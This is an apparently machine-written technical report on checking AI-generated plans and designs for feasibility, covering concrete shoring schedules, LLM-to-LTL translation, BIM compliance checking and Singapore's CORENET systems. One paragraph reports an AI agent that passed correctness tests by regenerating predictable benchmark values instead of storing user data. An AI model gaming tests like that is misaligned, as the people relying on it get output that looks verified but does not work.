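# Checking AI-generated plans and designs for feasibility before they are carried out

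## What makes a plan feasible and what a check can establish

AI systems now draft building layouts, machine parts, chip designs and long sequences of instructions for people, robots or other software to follow. In this report, a *plan* is any AI output that someone will act on. A plan is *feasible* if someone can carry it out within the physical, legal and policy limits that apply. Feasibility checking compares a plan with those limits before anyone acts on it. Building departments, chip makers and mechanical engineers have checked designs this way for decades, and much of what works for AI-generated plans comes from them.

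In an invented example, a contractor asks a language model for a schedule for the upper floors of a concrete apartment block. The model returns a weekly cycle in which crews pour the third-floor slab on Monday, take down the formwork and props beneath it on Tuesday and carry them up a level, then pour the fourth floor on Thursday. This schedule cannot work, although it is tidy, uses the right vocabulary and keeps every crew busy. The props hold the slab up until the concrete has hardened, and on Tuesday the concrete has about a third of its eventual strength.

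That third comes from a standard formula, which Ausweger, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Early-Age Evolution of Strength, Stiffness, and Non-Aging Creep of Concretes*, take from an international model code for concrete structures:

f(t) = f₂₈ · exp[ s · (1 − √(28/t)) ]

Here t is the age of the concrete in days, f₂₈ is its strength at 28 days, and s depends on the cement (0.25 for a common type). At 20 °C the formula gives 34% of the 28-day strength after one day, 60% after three and 78% after seven.

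The strength the slab needs depends on its load. *Safety During Construction of Concrete Buildings* (Lew, 1976) gives the example of an 8-inch slab that weighs 100 pounds per square foot and is designed to carry another 40 pounds per square foot of occupants and furniture. During construction, the slab must carry its own weight plus about 20 pounds per square foot of workers and materials, so it needs 120/140, or 86%, of its design strength. By the formula, it reaches 86% after nearly eleven days, about ten days later than Tuesday.

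Contractors do remove a floor's temporary supports early, because they want to reuse them on the next floor and, by Lew's account, the supports can make up 60% of the cost of concrete construction. But they then put props back under the bare slab, a step called reshoring, which the invented schedule omits.

Something similar happened in Virginia on 2 March 1973, when part of an apartment tower under construction collapsed and killed fourteen workers. Leyendecker and Fattal (1977), in *Investigation of the Skyline Plaza Collapse in Fairfax County, Virginia*, concluded that removing the forms from under a four-day-old slab was a major contributing factor.

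### Physical, regulatory and policy constraints

A *constraint* is a condition that a plan must satisfy, and a *specification* is the written or formal list of a plan's constraints. A *checker* accepts or rejects the plan based on that list. It can be a rule program, a simulator, a proof tool, a language model or a person.

The strength a slab needs is a physical constraint that nobody can waive, though the figure varies from job to job. Construct (2020), a British concrete contractors' association, reproduces a 2004 case study of a London development where slabs with a specified strength of 40 newtons per square millimetre had to reach 22 before the contractor could remove the formwork, or 25 if they had balconies. The contractor never removed it before the third day, and crushed test cubes confirmed the strength.

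Whether a plan meets regulations or guidance is a separate question from whether the slab is safe, so a checker has to test both. OSHA's *Requirements for cast-in-place concrete*, the American workplace-safety rule, forbids an employer to remove props until the employer has determined that the concrete is strong enough. The employer can do this by following removal conditions set out in the project's plans or by using a standard strength test. A contractor who does neither breaks the rule by removing the props, even if the slab has fully hardened and is safe. A plan can also follow guidance and still be unsafe. Lew cites an American guideline that let props be removed, with reshores to follow, at 55 to 65% of design strength, and argues that the minimum should be considerably higher than 55%.

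Policy constraints are rules an organisation sets for itself. The contractor might require a named engineer to countersign before anyone touches a prop. This requirement is neither physical nor legal, and the firm could drop it at any time, but until it does, its staff may not carry out a schedule that lacks the countersignature.

A feasible plan can still be a bad one. Leaving every prop in place for 28 days would satisfy the constraints above, but it would be a very poor schedule because expensive formwork would stand idle. Judging whether a plan is good involves cost, taste and purpose, which reasonable people weigh differently. Feasibility is a narrower question, which is a large part of why a program can help to answer it.

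### Why a convincing plan is weak evidence

People tend to trust a schedule that looks competent. With human authors this is somewhat justified, because someone who knows the vocabulary of formwork has probably spent time on a construction site. The same inference doesn't hold for a generative model. Its training rewards output that resembles the valid plans in its data, so its plans look valid whether or not they work. Changing "eleven days" to "one day", or dropping the reshoring line, would not make the text read any worse.

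The strength of a good appearance as evidence of feasibility is the share of feasible plans that look good divided by the share of infeasible plans that look good. For example, if 98% of feasible schedules and 94% of infeasible ones read well (these numbers are invented), reading well multiplies the odds that a schedule is feasible by only about 1.04.

Researchers in different fields have found that a plausible plan may not be feasible. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reasonable-looking steps in generated action sequences often violate preconditions, the things that must be true before an action can happen. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a robot may be unable to execute a linguistically plausible reading of an instruction.

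A design's appearance is also unreliable evidence that it will work. According to *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026), generated CAD models (computer drawings of parts) look plausible, but there is no guarantee that the parts function or can be made. The usual scores for such models miss this problem because they measure geometric similarity. *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (2026) concludes more generally that similarity and performance need different evidence. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025) describes odd-looking simulated machines that do their task very well, so a reviewer who judges by eye will reject some good designs as well as accept bad ones.

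### What a check does, and when a pass means something

Every check extracts a description E(p) from a plan p, such as a list of dated steps or a table of dimensions, and tests it against a set of rules R using a model M of how the world behaves. For the slab, E(p) has the props removed at age one day, R requires a strength of at least 86% at removal, and M is the strength formula. The formula gives 34%, so the plan fails.

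A pass is a statement about E(p), R and M. It carries over to the building site only if four things hold:

1. The extraction is faithful: E(p) describes what p really proposes.
2. The rules are complete: R covers every limit that applies.
3. The model is accurate: where it matters for R, the world behaves as M predicts.
4. The plan that people or machines execute is p.

When one of these fails, the checker may accept an infeasible plan (a *false pass*), reject a feasible one (a *false alarm*), or get the right answer by luck.

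Extraction goes wrong easily. Suppose the schedule had said only "strip the third floor". In Lew's glossary, formwork is the part that touches the concrete and shores are the members that hold the formwork up. A program that took "strip" to mean removing only the formwork would record the shores as still standing and pass the plan, even if the planner meant both. Extraction from drawings is harder. *Engineering as Code* (2026) points out that a building model stores shapes and positions, so a checker that needs to know which rooms form a fire compartment has to infer this from the geometry, and loses information in doing so.

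Incomplete rules are harder to notice, because nothing in the output marks the gap. If the invented schedule were corrected so that the props came out on day eleven, it would satisfy the 86% rule, but crews would still pour the fourth floor onto a third floor with nothing underneath. The third-floor slab would then carry its own 100 pounds per square foot plus another 100 of wet concrete, when it was designed for 140, and waiting longer would not help. The 86% rule allowed for workers and materials, but no rule covered the weight of the next floor.

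*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to speed up a data store. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. The requirements did not include storing the data that users supplied.

A checker with a sound rule can still approve an unsafe plan if its model is wrong, as the Skyline Plaza collapse illustrates. The collapse began at a four-day-old slab with a specified strength of 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The formula above, which assumes 20 °C, predicts 66% of that strength after four days, or just under 2,000 psi. Leyendecker and Fattal calculated that with all the forms removed, the concrete around the critical columns needed at most about 1,920 psi. A checker using the formula would therefore have narrowly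 approved removing the forms. But the air had averaged 45 °F (7 °C), concrete hardens slowly in the cold, and the investigators estimated the real strength at about 1,200 psi. The comparison is rough because the formula is newer than the building and assumes other cements. A model can also be too cautious. Ausweger and colleagues report that some modern concretes harden much faster than the formula predicts, and for those a checker would raise false alarms.

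M includes the checker's assumptions about the current state of the world as well as physical laws. Kim and colleagues describe a cabinet door that looks accessible in a robot's map of the scene but is jammed from the inside. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes more generally that a program verified against a correct specification can still act unsafely if the observed state is wrong.

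Builders may also depart from a plan that passes review. The structural drawings for Skyline Plaza required two floors of props beneath any slab being poured, and a reviewer would have had no objection on that point. But removing the forms on the 22nd storey left only one floor of props. Smaller departures are routine. Lew cites a survey of 40 British sites in which 60% of the props leaned by more than 5/16 of an inch in three feet. The American standard allowed 1/8 of an inch.

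Krentsel and colleagues use a similar scheme for software, in which the *requirement gap* is the difference between the stated requirements and what people want, and the *model gap* is the difference between the model and the world. Extraction and execution cause fewer problems in software because the code that passes the test is usually the code that runs. With a drawing, somebody has to read it into the checker and somebody else has to build from it.

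They also name an *evaluation gap*, where the checker misapplies its own rules, typically because its tests do not cover every case. A mathematical proof can close this gap but not the other two, which seems to be what people most often miss about formally verified plans. Kim and colleagues call such assurance "specification-relative", meaning that it covers only what the verifier can observe and formalise.

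### How building permits and chip releases work

In most cities an owner needs a permit before starting a substantial building. The applicant submits drawings, structural calculations and specifications to the local building department. Reviewers compare them with the current code, which often incorporates national standards by reference. Fairfax County's code, for example, incorporated the American Concrete Institute's code when engineers designed Skyline Plaza. The reviewers send written comments and the applicant revises and resubmits, sometimes several times, before the department approves the drawings and issues the permit. Inspectors then visit at fixed stages, for instance before concrete covers the reinforcing steel, and again before anyone moves in. Some parts of a project get less attention than others. Lew complains that temporary supports get the bare minimum of engineering, and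 the formwork sheets submitted to Fairfax County for Skyline Plaza did not mention lateral bracing.

A chip goes through more stages than a house, with far more automation. Engineers define the architecture, write code that describes the circuit's behaviour, and run large numbers of tests on it in simulation. Software turns the code into logic gates, places the gates, routes the wires between them and produces a layout file for the factory. The team then confirms that signals arrive on time, that the layout matches the intended circuit, and that the layout passes a design rule check (DRC), an automatic test against the manufacturer's geometric limits. The next step is *sign-off*, the formal acceptance that releases a design for manufacture, construction or execution. For a house, this is the building department's approval. After sign-off, the team sends the file to the factory, a step called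 tape-out. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), which describes an AI agent that designs processors, puts the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars and reports that verification often takes over half of a chip project's total spending.

Both trades pay for this because mistakes become much more expensive once the work begins. If a reviewer finds an error, fixing it means redrawing a sheet and perhaps a delay of a few weeks. If the error is missed, it will be in every chip of the batch after tape-out, or in a floor with people under it after the pour. Where an action is easy to carry out and undo, as with edits to a draft document, trying the plan and watching what happens can be the better check. An AI agent can't test a plan this way when the plan involves ordering steel or telling a crew to remove the props.

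## Turning a plan or design into a form a program can check

Before a program can test a plan, someone has to describe the plan as data. The previous section called this description E(p). The program can only apply a rule if the format includes the information the rule needs. For example, it can't apply a fire-resistance rule to a file that doesn't list materials.

### What each format keeps and loses

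| Format | What a program can check | What is lost or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Whether required items appear, and little else without translation | Quantities, conditions and steps that the writer took for granted |
| Drawing (PDF or scan) | Printed text and, after image analysis, lengths and areas | Which lines are walls and how rooms connect |
| Building information model | Sizes, positions and recorded properties of walls, doors and rooms | Relations that nobody entered, such as which walls enclose a fire compartment |
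| Executable CAD program | Whether the program runs and produces a closed solid, and that solid's dimensions | Loads, materials and purpose, unless the author adds them |
| Chip layout file | Width, spacing and overlap of every shape on every layer | What the circuit is for |
| State-transition model | Order of actions, preconditions, whether the plan reaches its goal | Distances, weights and durations, unless someone encodes them |

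A *building information model* (BIM) is a digital model of a building that stores geometry and data for its walls, doors and other parts. IFC is its open file format. An executable CAD program is a script that constructs a part when it runs, so an engineer can change one number and get a new part.

Putting a design into a form a program can check is easiest in chip design, because the design rule check reads the same layout file that the team sends to the factory. This leaves little room for the checked design to differ from the manufactured one. Plans written in prose are the hardest to convert, and language models write prose by default.

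### Translating a three-step plan

Action plans are often translated into a *Kripke structure*, a set of states with permitted transitions between them. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as K = (S, S₀, R, L). S is the finite set of states, S₀ contains the possible starting states, R contains the permitted transitions, and L lists the facts that hold in each state.

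In this method, a language model translates a plan in four steps. The example here is a shortened version of the invented concrete-pouring schedule: "Pour the third-floor slab. Move its props up a level. Pour the fourth-floor slab."

1. Turn the relevant facts into true-or-false variables: *poured3*, *hard3* (the third-floor concrete is strong enough), *props_up* and *poured4*.
2. Set the initial values. All four start as false.
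3. Give each action its preconditions and effects. Pouring the third floor makes *poured3* true. Moving the props requires *poured3* and *hard3*, and makes *props_up* true. Pouring the fourth floor requires *props_up*, and makes *poured4* true. If a precondition fails, nothing changes.
4. Add a counter, *stage*, that takes the actions in the plan's order.

The goal becomes a formula in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which is ordinary logic with operators for time. F p means that p becomes true at some point, G p that p always holds, X p that p holds at the next step, and p U q that p holds until q does. Here the goal is F(*poured4*).

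The structure has one state for each value of the counter. The last column of this table shows what happens if the translator leaves out the rule that moving the props requires *hard3*.

| Stage | True facts, faithful translation | True facts, *hard3* forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none |
| After "pour third floor" | *poured3* | *poured3* |
| After "move props" | *poured3* | *poured3*, *props_up* |
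| After "pour fourth floor" | *poured3* | *poured3*, *props_up*, *poured4* |

A *model checker* is a program that searches the permitted runs for one that breaks the formula. With the faithful translation, it finds a run in which the props never move and *poured4* stays false, because no action makes *hard3* true. It returns this run as a counterexample, which shows the planner where the schedule got stuck. The other translation omits the hardening condition, so F(*poured4*) holds and the schedule passes. The model checker worked correctly both times. The condition is easy to miss because none of the three sentences mentions hardening.

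### How well language models do this translation

Ramani and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested the method on PlanBench, a collection of planning puzzles for language models. PlanBench's verification task is to explain why a plan fails, which they simplified to deciding whether the plan is valid. Given one worked example, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each translated every plan into a structure and a formula, which the model checker NuSMV evaluated. Plans whose translation NuSMV could not parse counted as "unknown". For comparison, both models also judged the plans without translating them.

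| Model and method | Unknown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and model checker | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5, translation and model checker | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, so about 41% of the plans accepted using GPT-4o's translations were invalid. Recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepted. The accuracy figures leave out the unknowns. If unknowns are counted as missing answers, the formal route gave the right verdict on about 89% of all plans with GPT-5 and 34% with GPT-4o.

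Direct judgement therefore did better on every measure with both models, and took between a third and half of the time. Ramani and colleagues still favour the formal route because a model checker's verdict follows logically from its input, a guarantee that a language model's direct judgement lacks. But the guarantee covers only the translation, which a language model also wrote. In some cases GPT-5's structure passed without fully reflecting the plan's intent.

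Translation may still be useful despite this result. Direct judgement reached 99.6% on these puzzles, which left almost no room for improvement, and both models are now well behind the best. Translation also produces a list of preconditions that an engineer can inspect, and the engineer can notice that *hard3* is missing.

### Formulas that parse but are wrong

Most incorrect translations are grammatical. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o, given five examples, wrote well-formed LTL 78.2% of the time, but only 14.7% of its formulas were equivalent to the correct one. It often used names that did not match the facts it had been given, or invented facts. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts errors by type, and one formula can have several. Only 2 errors were in syntax. In 32 cases part of the requirement was missing, in 29 a fact was wrongly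 formulated, and in 23 the formula could be true even when the plan broke the requirement.

Some translation errors come from small words. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on requirements from two aerospace systems, reports that GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple negation where the engineers meant "until a condition occurs".

Order is also easy to lose. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, translate "Heat water, add tea, serve" as

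F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

A robot could satisfy this formula by serving an empty cup and heating the water afterwards. Nesting the operators, as in F(heat_water ∧ F(add_tea ∧ F(serve))), would keep the order. Their software checks only the syntax of formulas, so both versions pass. Losing the order does limited harm there because a language model makes the final judgement and uses the formula only for guidance. A model checker would apply the formula exactly as written, so it would accept a plan that serves the empty cup first.

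*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in translations into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems. A generated problem can parse and have a solution but still misstate the starting situation or the goal. Translations by newer models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) also often passed all the automatic checks but matched the reference version less reliably.

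### Extracting data from drawings and building models

Reviewing a building design requires data from several kinds of file. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, built a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that reads surface areas, tilts and insulation values from a building model. Lighting schedules and descriptions of heating and cooling systems are usually in PDF specifications, so the system converts those pages to images and reads the text with optical character recognition. It can then pass structured inputs to COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's energy-code checker. Wan and colleagues demonstrate the extraction on examples but give no error rate.

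The paper describes an error that unit conversion can cause. The American energy standard has one edition in feet and one in metres, and their limits don't match exactly. A limit of 25,000 square feet in one is 2,300 square metres in the other, although 25,000 square feet is 2,323 square metres. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore over the limit in the metric edition and under it in the other. The system converts units directly, so it can put such a building on the wrong side of the limit.

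When only a floor plan exists, a program has to measure the picture. Gautam, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks*, propose a sequence for apartment buildings:

1. Read the drawing's scale, and use the page size and image resolution to work out how many metres one pixel represents. At 1:100 and 300 dots per inch, a pixel is about 8.5 millimetres.
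2. Outline each room as a polygon with corners (xᵢ, yᵢ), and calculate its area with the shoelace formula, ½ |Σ (xᵢyᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁yᵢ)|.
3. Store rooms, doors and windows in a structured file, along with a graph of which rooms connect.
4. Compare the stored values with the rules, such as a minimum internal area of 70 m² for a two-bedroom apartment.

An error in the scale changes every calculated area by the square of the error in length. Suppose someone saves an A1 sheet at A3 size with "1:100" still printed on it. Every length would come out at half its real value, so an 80 m² apartment would measure 20 m² and the checker would reject a good design.

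A report can give two different areas for the same apartment. In sample output from Gautam and colleagues, the extracted area is 80.0 m² and the pass message gives 82.0 m². Both figures exceed the 70 m² minimum, but if the minimum were 81 m², the result would depend on which figure the program used.

*AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane et al., 2026) measured how well general-purpose models read architectural drawings. The models, which included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, correctly answered up to 95% of questions about printed text, but their accuracy in counting doors and windows was often only 40 to 55%.

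The count depends on definitions as well as on reading the drawing correctly. The benchmark's rules count a double-leaf door as two doors and a French door as a window. These conventions work for a benchmark, but a program that used them to check whether a room has two exits would pass a room whose only exit is a double-leaf door.

A building model avoids the image analysis, but language models still have trouble with it. *BIBIMBAP* (Kujat, Nithyanantham and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models 100 small tasks on IFC files and let them run code to inspect and edit each file. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 50.2% overall, 47.3% on questions about the building and 38.3% on those that needed a calculation. Models missed elements, used the wrong units or picked the wrong definition of a quantity. One model picked the correct entrance door only because it was first in the file, so a right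 answer can be weak evidence that the extraction works.

Some failures come from ordinary software faults. In *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (2026), problems such as failed IFC parsing and incorrect tool responses made up 14.8% of all errors and 35.3% of the errors in queries to the building model.

### Missing and outdated data

A correct rule can return a wrong verdict when the data behind it is incomplete. Suppose a regulation requires every door in a certain wall to resist fire for 30 minutes, and the architect left one door's rating blank. A programmer could write the rule in two ways:

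- Reject the design if any door has a rating below 30.
- Accept the design only if every door has a rating of at least 30.

With complete data, the two versions always agree. When the rating is blank, the first finds no rating below 30 and passes the design, and the second rejects it. Neither verdict is justified, because nobody knows whether the door complies. Gautam and colleagues allow a third result, "indeterminable", which seems clearly right to me as a default for any checker, because someone then knows to look for the rating.

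According to *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025), existing platforms often require users to fill in missing information and correct errors by hand before checking can begin. Wan and colleagues suggest the software should at least list the missing or uncertain items for a person to complete.

Outdated data is harder to spot than a blank, because the field contains a plausible value. If an architect exports the design on Monday and narrows a corridor on Tuesday, a check of Monday's file can pass the corridor based on its old width. Kujat and colleagues found that when models edited a design, they often deleted an element but left related parts behind, such as the opening in the wall where a door had been. A program that tests the fire rating of every door would have no door to test at that opening, so it would pass a fire wall with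 a hole in it.

### Checking a plan that nobody will carry out

In all these cases, the checker examines a different plan from the one that people or machines carry out. The most troubling case is when the translator improves the plan while converting it into a form the program can check.

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of planning puzzles with constraints, such as that a green door must stay locked. Its verifier requires actions in a fixed format. If a language model writes an action that deviates from the format, the verifier replaces it with the valid action at the smallest *edit distance*, meaning the one reached with the fewest single-character changes. It then validates the corrected plan.

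This is reasonable for a benchmark, because it prevents a typing slip from counting as a planning mistake and a wrong guess hurts nobody. On a building site the same step would be dangerous. Suppose the schedule for a twelve-storey building includes the line "strip level 13". "Strip level 1", "strip level 3" and "strip level 12" each differ from it by one character. Whichever the program picks, it checks a schedule that the planner did not write, and the crew may then receive the original schedule marked as approved. Edit distance measures differences in spelling, which have little to do with consequences. For example, "lock" and "unlock" are only two characters apart.

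A language model can make the same kind of repair less visibly. When asked to formalise the invented concrete schedule, it might add the missing reshoring step because sensible schedules have one. The more the model has learned about construction, the more likely this is. VerifyLLM also moves, removes and adds steps, but it returns the rewritten plan, so the robot can carry out the version that the software examined.

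### Remedies and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to have the agent write the plan in the checkable form from the start. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) does this for farm robots. A language model writes each mission in a fixed XML format, and a converter that uses no language model turns the XML into input for the model checker SPIN. The robot's software reads the same XML, which removes most of the gap between the checked plan and the executed one.

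However, the agent can plan only what the format can express. To move from orchards to row crops, Zuzuárregui and Carpin had to extend the list of robot actions from five to nine. SPIN also needs an LTL formula to check the mission against, so a separate language model translates the user's request into one. The system then generates example runs that would satisfy the formula, and a person or a third model decides whether they match the request. This step caught a misreading of the ambiguous request "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". If the mission and the formula disagree, the system has no way to determine which is wrong. It treats the formula as wrong first and then the mission, and retries up to ten times.

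Over five attempts per mission, eleven of fourteen missions succeeded every time, and the other three succeeded in 80%, 40% and 40% of attempts. One of the eleven involved planting a 300-foot row of beans in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the formula covered the sequence of actions, and no constraint required the robot to stay inside the field.

Rejecting whatever the program cannot parse takes much less work, and it would have stopped the "level 13" schedule. But it also discards some valid plans. In the study by Ramani and colleagues, it would have rejected 35% of GPT-4o's translations and 7% of GPT-5's, including translations of valid plans. This check also catches only malformed output, so Rosa and colleagues add a test for undeclared objects and misused terms, run a planner and a plan validator, and have a language model compare the result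 with the original text. They return each rejected translation to the translating model with specific feedback, allowing up to three attempts in total.

Parsing misses errors in well-formed formulas. Translating a formula back into English and comparing it with the original instruction is meant to catch them. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to translate the formula back and another to score how well the result matches the instruction. It also translates each instruction into a formula five times and measures how often the results agree. The system combines these measures into one score and withholds any formula that fails a threshold, which is set so that, on average, at most 10% of all inputs produce a wrong formula that the system accepts.

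The scores are only moderately informative. In tests with a logic for timed signals, a wrong formula got a more suspicious score than a correct one 63% of the time with back-translation alone and 71% with both signals, compared with 50% for guessing. Even when repeated translations agreed, 37.5% were wrong. To stay within the 10% budget, the system accepted only 34.7% of the translations. Because the budget is a share of all inputs, up to about 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong. For LTL, where GPT-5.2 got more than half of the translations wrong, no threshold met the budget, so the system accepted nothing.

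## Turning written regulations into executable checks

A program that can read a building model still needs rules to apply to it. People write building regulations for other people, and even a short clause can leave a programmer with several decisions to make. Singapore has been turning its regulations into software since the 1990s, and its engineers ran into many of the problems that language models have today.

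### From CORENET to CORENET X

The idea of turning written regulations into executable checks predates building information models. *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis* (Solihin and Eastman, 2016) traces it to 1966, when Fenves expressed structural codes as decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the result of each.

Singapore's government launched CORENET, the Construction and Real Estate Network, in 1995 to modernise how the building trade exchanges information and obtains approvals. AECbytes' *CORENET e-PlanCheck* reports that CORENET's first code checker, BP-Expert, failed. It worked from two-dimensional drawings, covered few clauses and could not handle inconsistent data. Work on a replacement, e-PlanCheck, began in September 2000, using IFC building models.

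An IFC file describes an apartment as a collection of rooms, which is not enough information to apply a fire code. The software company novaCITYNETS therefore added a layer called FORNAX, whose objects include their own calculations. For example, one rule allows at most 20 metres between any point in an apartment and the nearest exit. The program lists the apartment's rooms, finds the point in each room farthest from the door, and calculates the walking distance from there to the exit.

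Solihin, a former product manager at novaCITYNETS, reports with Eastman that working out what a rule meant could take 30% of the time needed to implement it. Analysts interviewed the officials responsible for each rule and wrote down its assumptions, exceptions and logic. Developers who had taken no part in the interpretation then turned these documents into code. The developers, and later the testers, had to interpret the documents again, and they often lost some of the meaning.

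In 2016, Solihin and Eastman knew of no comparable system since e-PlanCheck, although South Korea had recently started one. Solihin, Dimyadi and Lee wrote in *In Search of Open and Practical Language-Driven BIM-Based Automated Rule Checking Systems* (2018) that barriers still kept the field from moving beyond proofs of concept.

Singapore's current system, CORENET X, has so far changed how designers submit projects more than how anyone checks them. Eight agencies regulate building there, and the old process had more than 20 approval points, according to CORENET X's *About the New Submission Process*. The new process has three, and design teams submit building models in a Singaporean version of IFC.

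The government has changed the timetable for CORENET X several times. An early circular set April 2025 as the date from which new projects had to use the system. The Building and Construction Authority (BCA, 2025) then decided to start with larger projects in October 2025. BCA's *Circular for Updates to CORENET X Implementation Plan* extended the requirement to all new projects from October 2026. But BCA's July press release, *New study shows cost and manpower savings from Design for Maintainability measures* (2026), dropped the requirement for small projects because the costs might outweigh the benefits. Since 1 October 2026, new projects with at least 5,000 square metres of floor area have had to use CORENET X, while smaller ones can stay on the older CORENET 2.0.

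Automatic checking has moved more slowly. CORENET X's *Model Checker*, an undated official page, describes a tool that designers run before submission to test whether the file is valid IFC, whether the required data is present, and whether the design meets selected regulations, such as those on headroom and the size of bicycle parking. The page lists the beta's release date as still to be announced. The planned scope is also modest. Lee, in *Speech by Minister Desmond Lee at the CORENET X 2nd Leadership Forum*, promised a checker for "selected deterministic rules", and BCA's *Technological Enablers* mentions "straightforward regulatory requirements". DailyCADCAM's *Solibri, AcePLP Launch Compliance Checker Beta for Singapore's Accessibility Code* (2025) reported that a separate checker for the accessibility code, which the software firms Solibri and AcePLP developed with BCA, entered public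 beta in December 2025.

### Four classes of rule

Some rules are much easier to program than others. *Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development* (Solihin and Eastman, 2015) sorts them into four classes by what a program needs to apply them.

| Class | What the program needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value stored in the model | Stair risers are between 100 and 180 mm high |
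| 2 | A value or relationship derived from several elements | A room of 50 m² or more has at least two doors |
| 3 | Additional geometry that the model does not contain | A wheelchair turning circle 1,525 mm across fits in the room |
| 4 | Proof that the proposed solution works | Everyone can leave before smoke blocks the escape route |

The examples for classes 1 to 3 come from *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026). The class 4 example is an illustration.

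A rule's class depends partly on how the file represents the building. AECbytes cites a clause that exempts stairs with five or fewer risers from having a handrail. A program can easily count the risers if the model lists them, but building models usually represent a staircase as a single volume, so the program has to find the steps first.

### Prescriptive and performance requirements

Most of the rules that programs check are *prescriptive*, meaning that they fix a dimension, a material or a rating, and the program compares one number with another. A *performance requirement* states a result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. The Singaporean kitchen rules that AECbytes lists include both kinds. The rule that the enclosure must resist fire for at least an hour is prescriptive, while the rule that a kitchen without mechanical ventilation must have "enough ventilation" is a performance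 requirement.

An engineer might calculate the airflow to show that ventilation is sufficient, and a reviewer would have to judge the assumptions, such as how many burners are lit and whether the window is open. A program can confirm that the engineer supplied a calculation, that its room dimensions match the model, and that the arithmetic is right, but it has no basis for judging whether the assumptions are reasonable.

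A language model writing code for this rule may pick a number for "enough", such as a window area of 5% of the floor area. The resulting checker will run without errors but enforce a threshold that isn't in the regulation. It would reject a kitchen with a small window and a good duct, and accept one with a large window that opens onto a sealed shaft. A checker should refer performance requirements to a person unless the authority has approved a numerical substitute.

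### A rule about parking bays

Prescriptive rules can be ambiguous too. Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARCHER*, work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and their main example is a rule that each parking bay must be 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. Before anyone writes code, an expert on the regulations turns the rule into a flow chart, called a *rule interpretation*:

1. Find the elements that could be parking bays. If an element's type is not a recognised one, return ALERT.
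2. If the name of its storey does not follow the naming scheme, return ALERT.
3. If the bay is on level 1 or above, return NA, because the rule exempts it.
4. Measure the bay. The longer side is the length and the shorter side the width.
5. If either side is 10 m or more, return MANUAL_CHECK, because the element is probably a modelling mistake.
6. If the length is at least 4.8 m and the width at least 2.4 m, return PASS. Otherwise return FAIL.

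After a FAIL verdict, the architect changes the design, and after an ALERT, the architect corrects the model because its data is incomplete or invalid. A person decides each MANUAL_CHECK case. Nobody acts on a PASS or an NA, so a wrong NA is as dangerous as a wrong PASS. For example, if the architect assigns a basement bay to level 1 by mistake, the bay gets an NA even if it is too small.

The flow chart leaves out how to measure the bay. Anand and colleagues compare four methods:

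- **Property only:** read the length and width stored with the bay.
- **Property with fallback:** read the stored values, and measure the shape only if there are none.
- **Footprint:** project the bay's shape onto the floor plan and measure the outline.
- **Bounding box:** find the smallest rectangle, at any angle, that encloses the bay.

| How the bay appears in the model | Property only | Property with fallback | Footprint | Bounding box |
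|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle with correct stored values | works | works | works | works |
| Stored values out of date | fails | fails | works | works |
| Painted lines with no enclosed area | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Skewed or not rectangular | fails | works | works | fails |
| Column intrudes on the clear width | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The fallback does not help with outdated values, because the program finds a number and never measures the shape. The bounding box overstates the length of skewed bays because it includes the empty corners. For example, a bay might have long sides of 4.5 m, set 2.4 m apart, with ends slanted at 60 degrees. The smallest rectangle around it is 2.4 m by 5.9 m, so the bay passes even though its long sides are shorter than the required 4.8 m.

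All four methods fail when a column intrudes because they measure only the bay, and the column is a separate object. If a column projects 30 cm into a bay 2.5 m wide, the stored width, the footprint and the bounding box all still give 2.5 m, although a driver has only 2.2 m at that point. To find the problem, the program must search for other objects inside the bay and subtract them. It also needs a rule about which intrusions matter. A column beside the car's doors is a nuisance, but one in a front corner may be harmless. The regulation does not specify this, and a programmer is not the right person to decide it.

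Anand and colleagues argue that this limitation is general, because designers can model the same physical layout in an unlimited number of ways and any fixed procedure will be right for only some of them. They therefore treat MANUAL_CHECK as a legitimate answer and don't try to eliminate it.

### How ARCHER writes a checker

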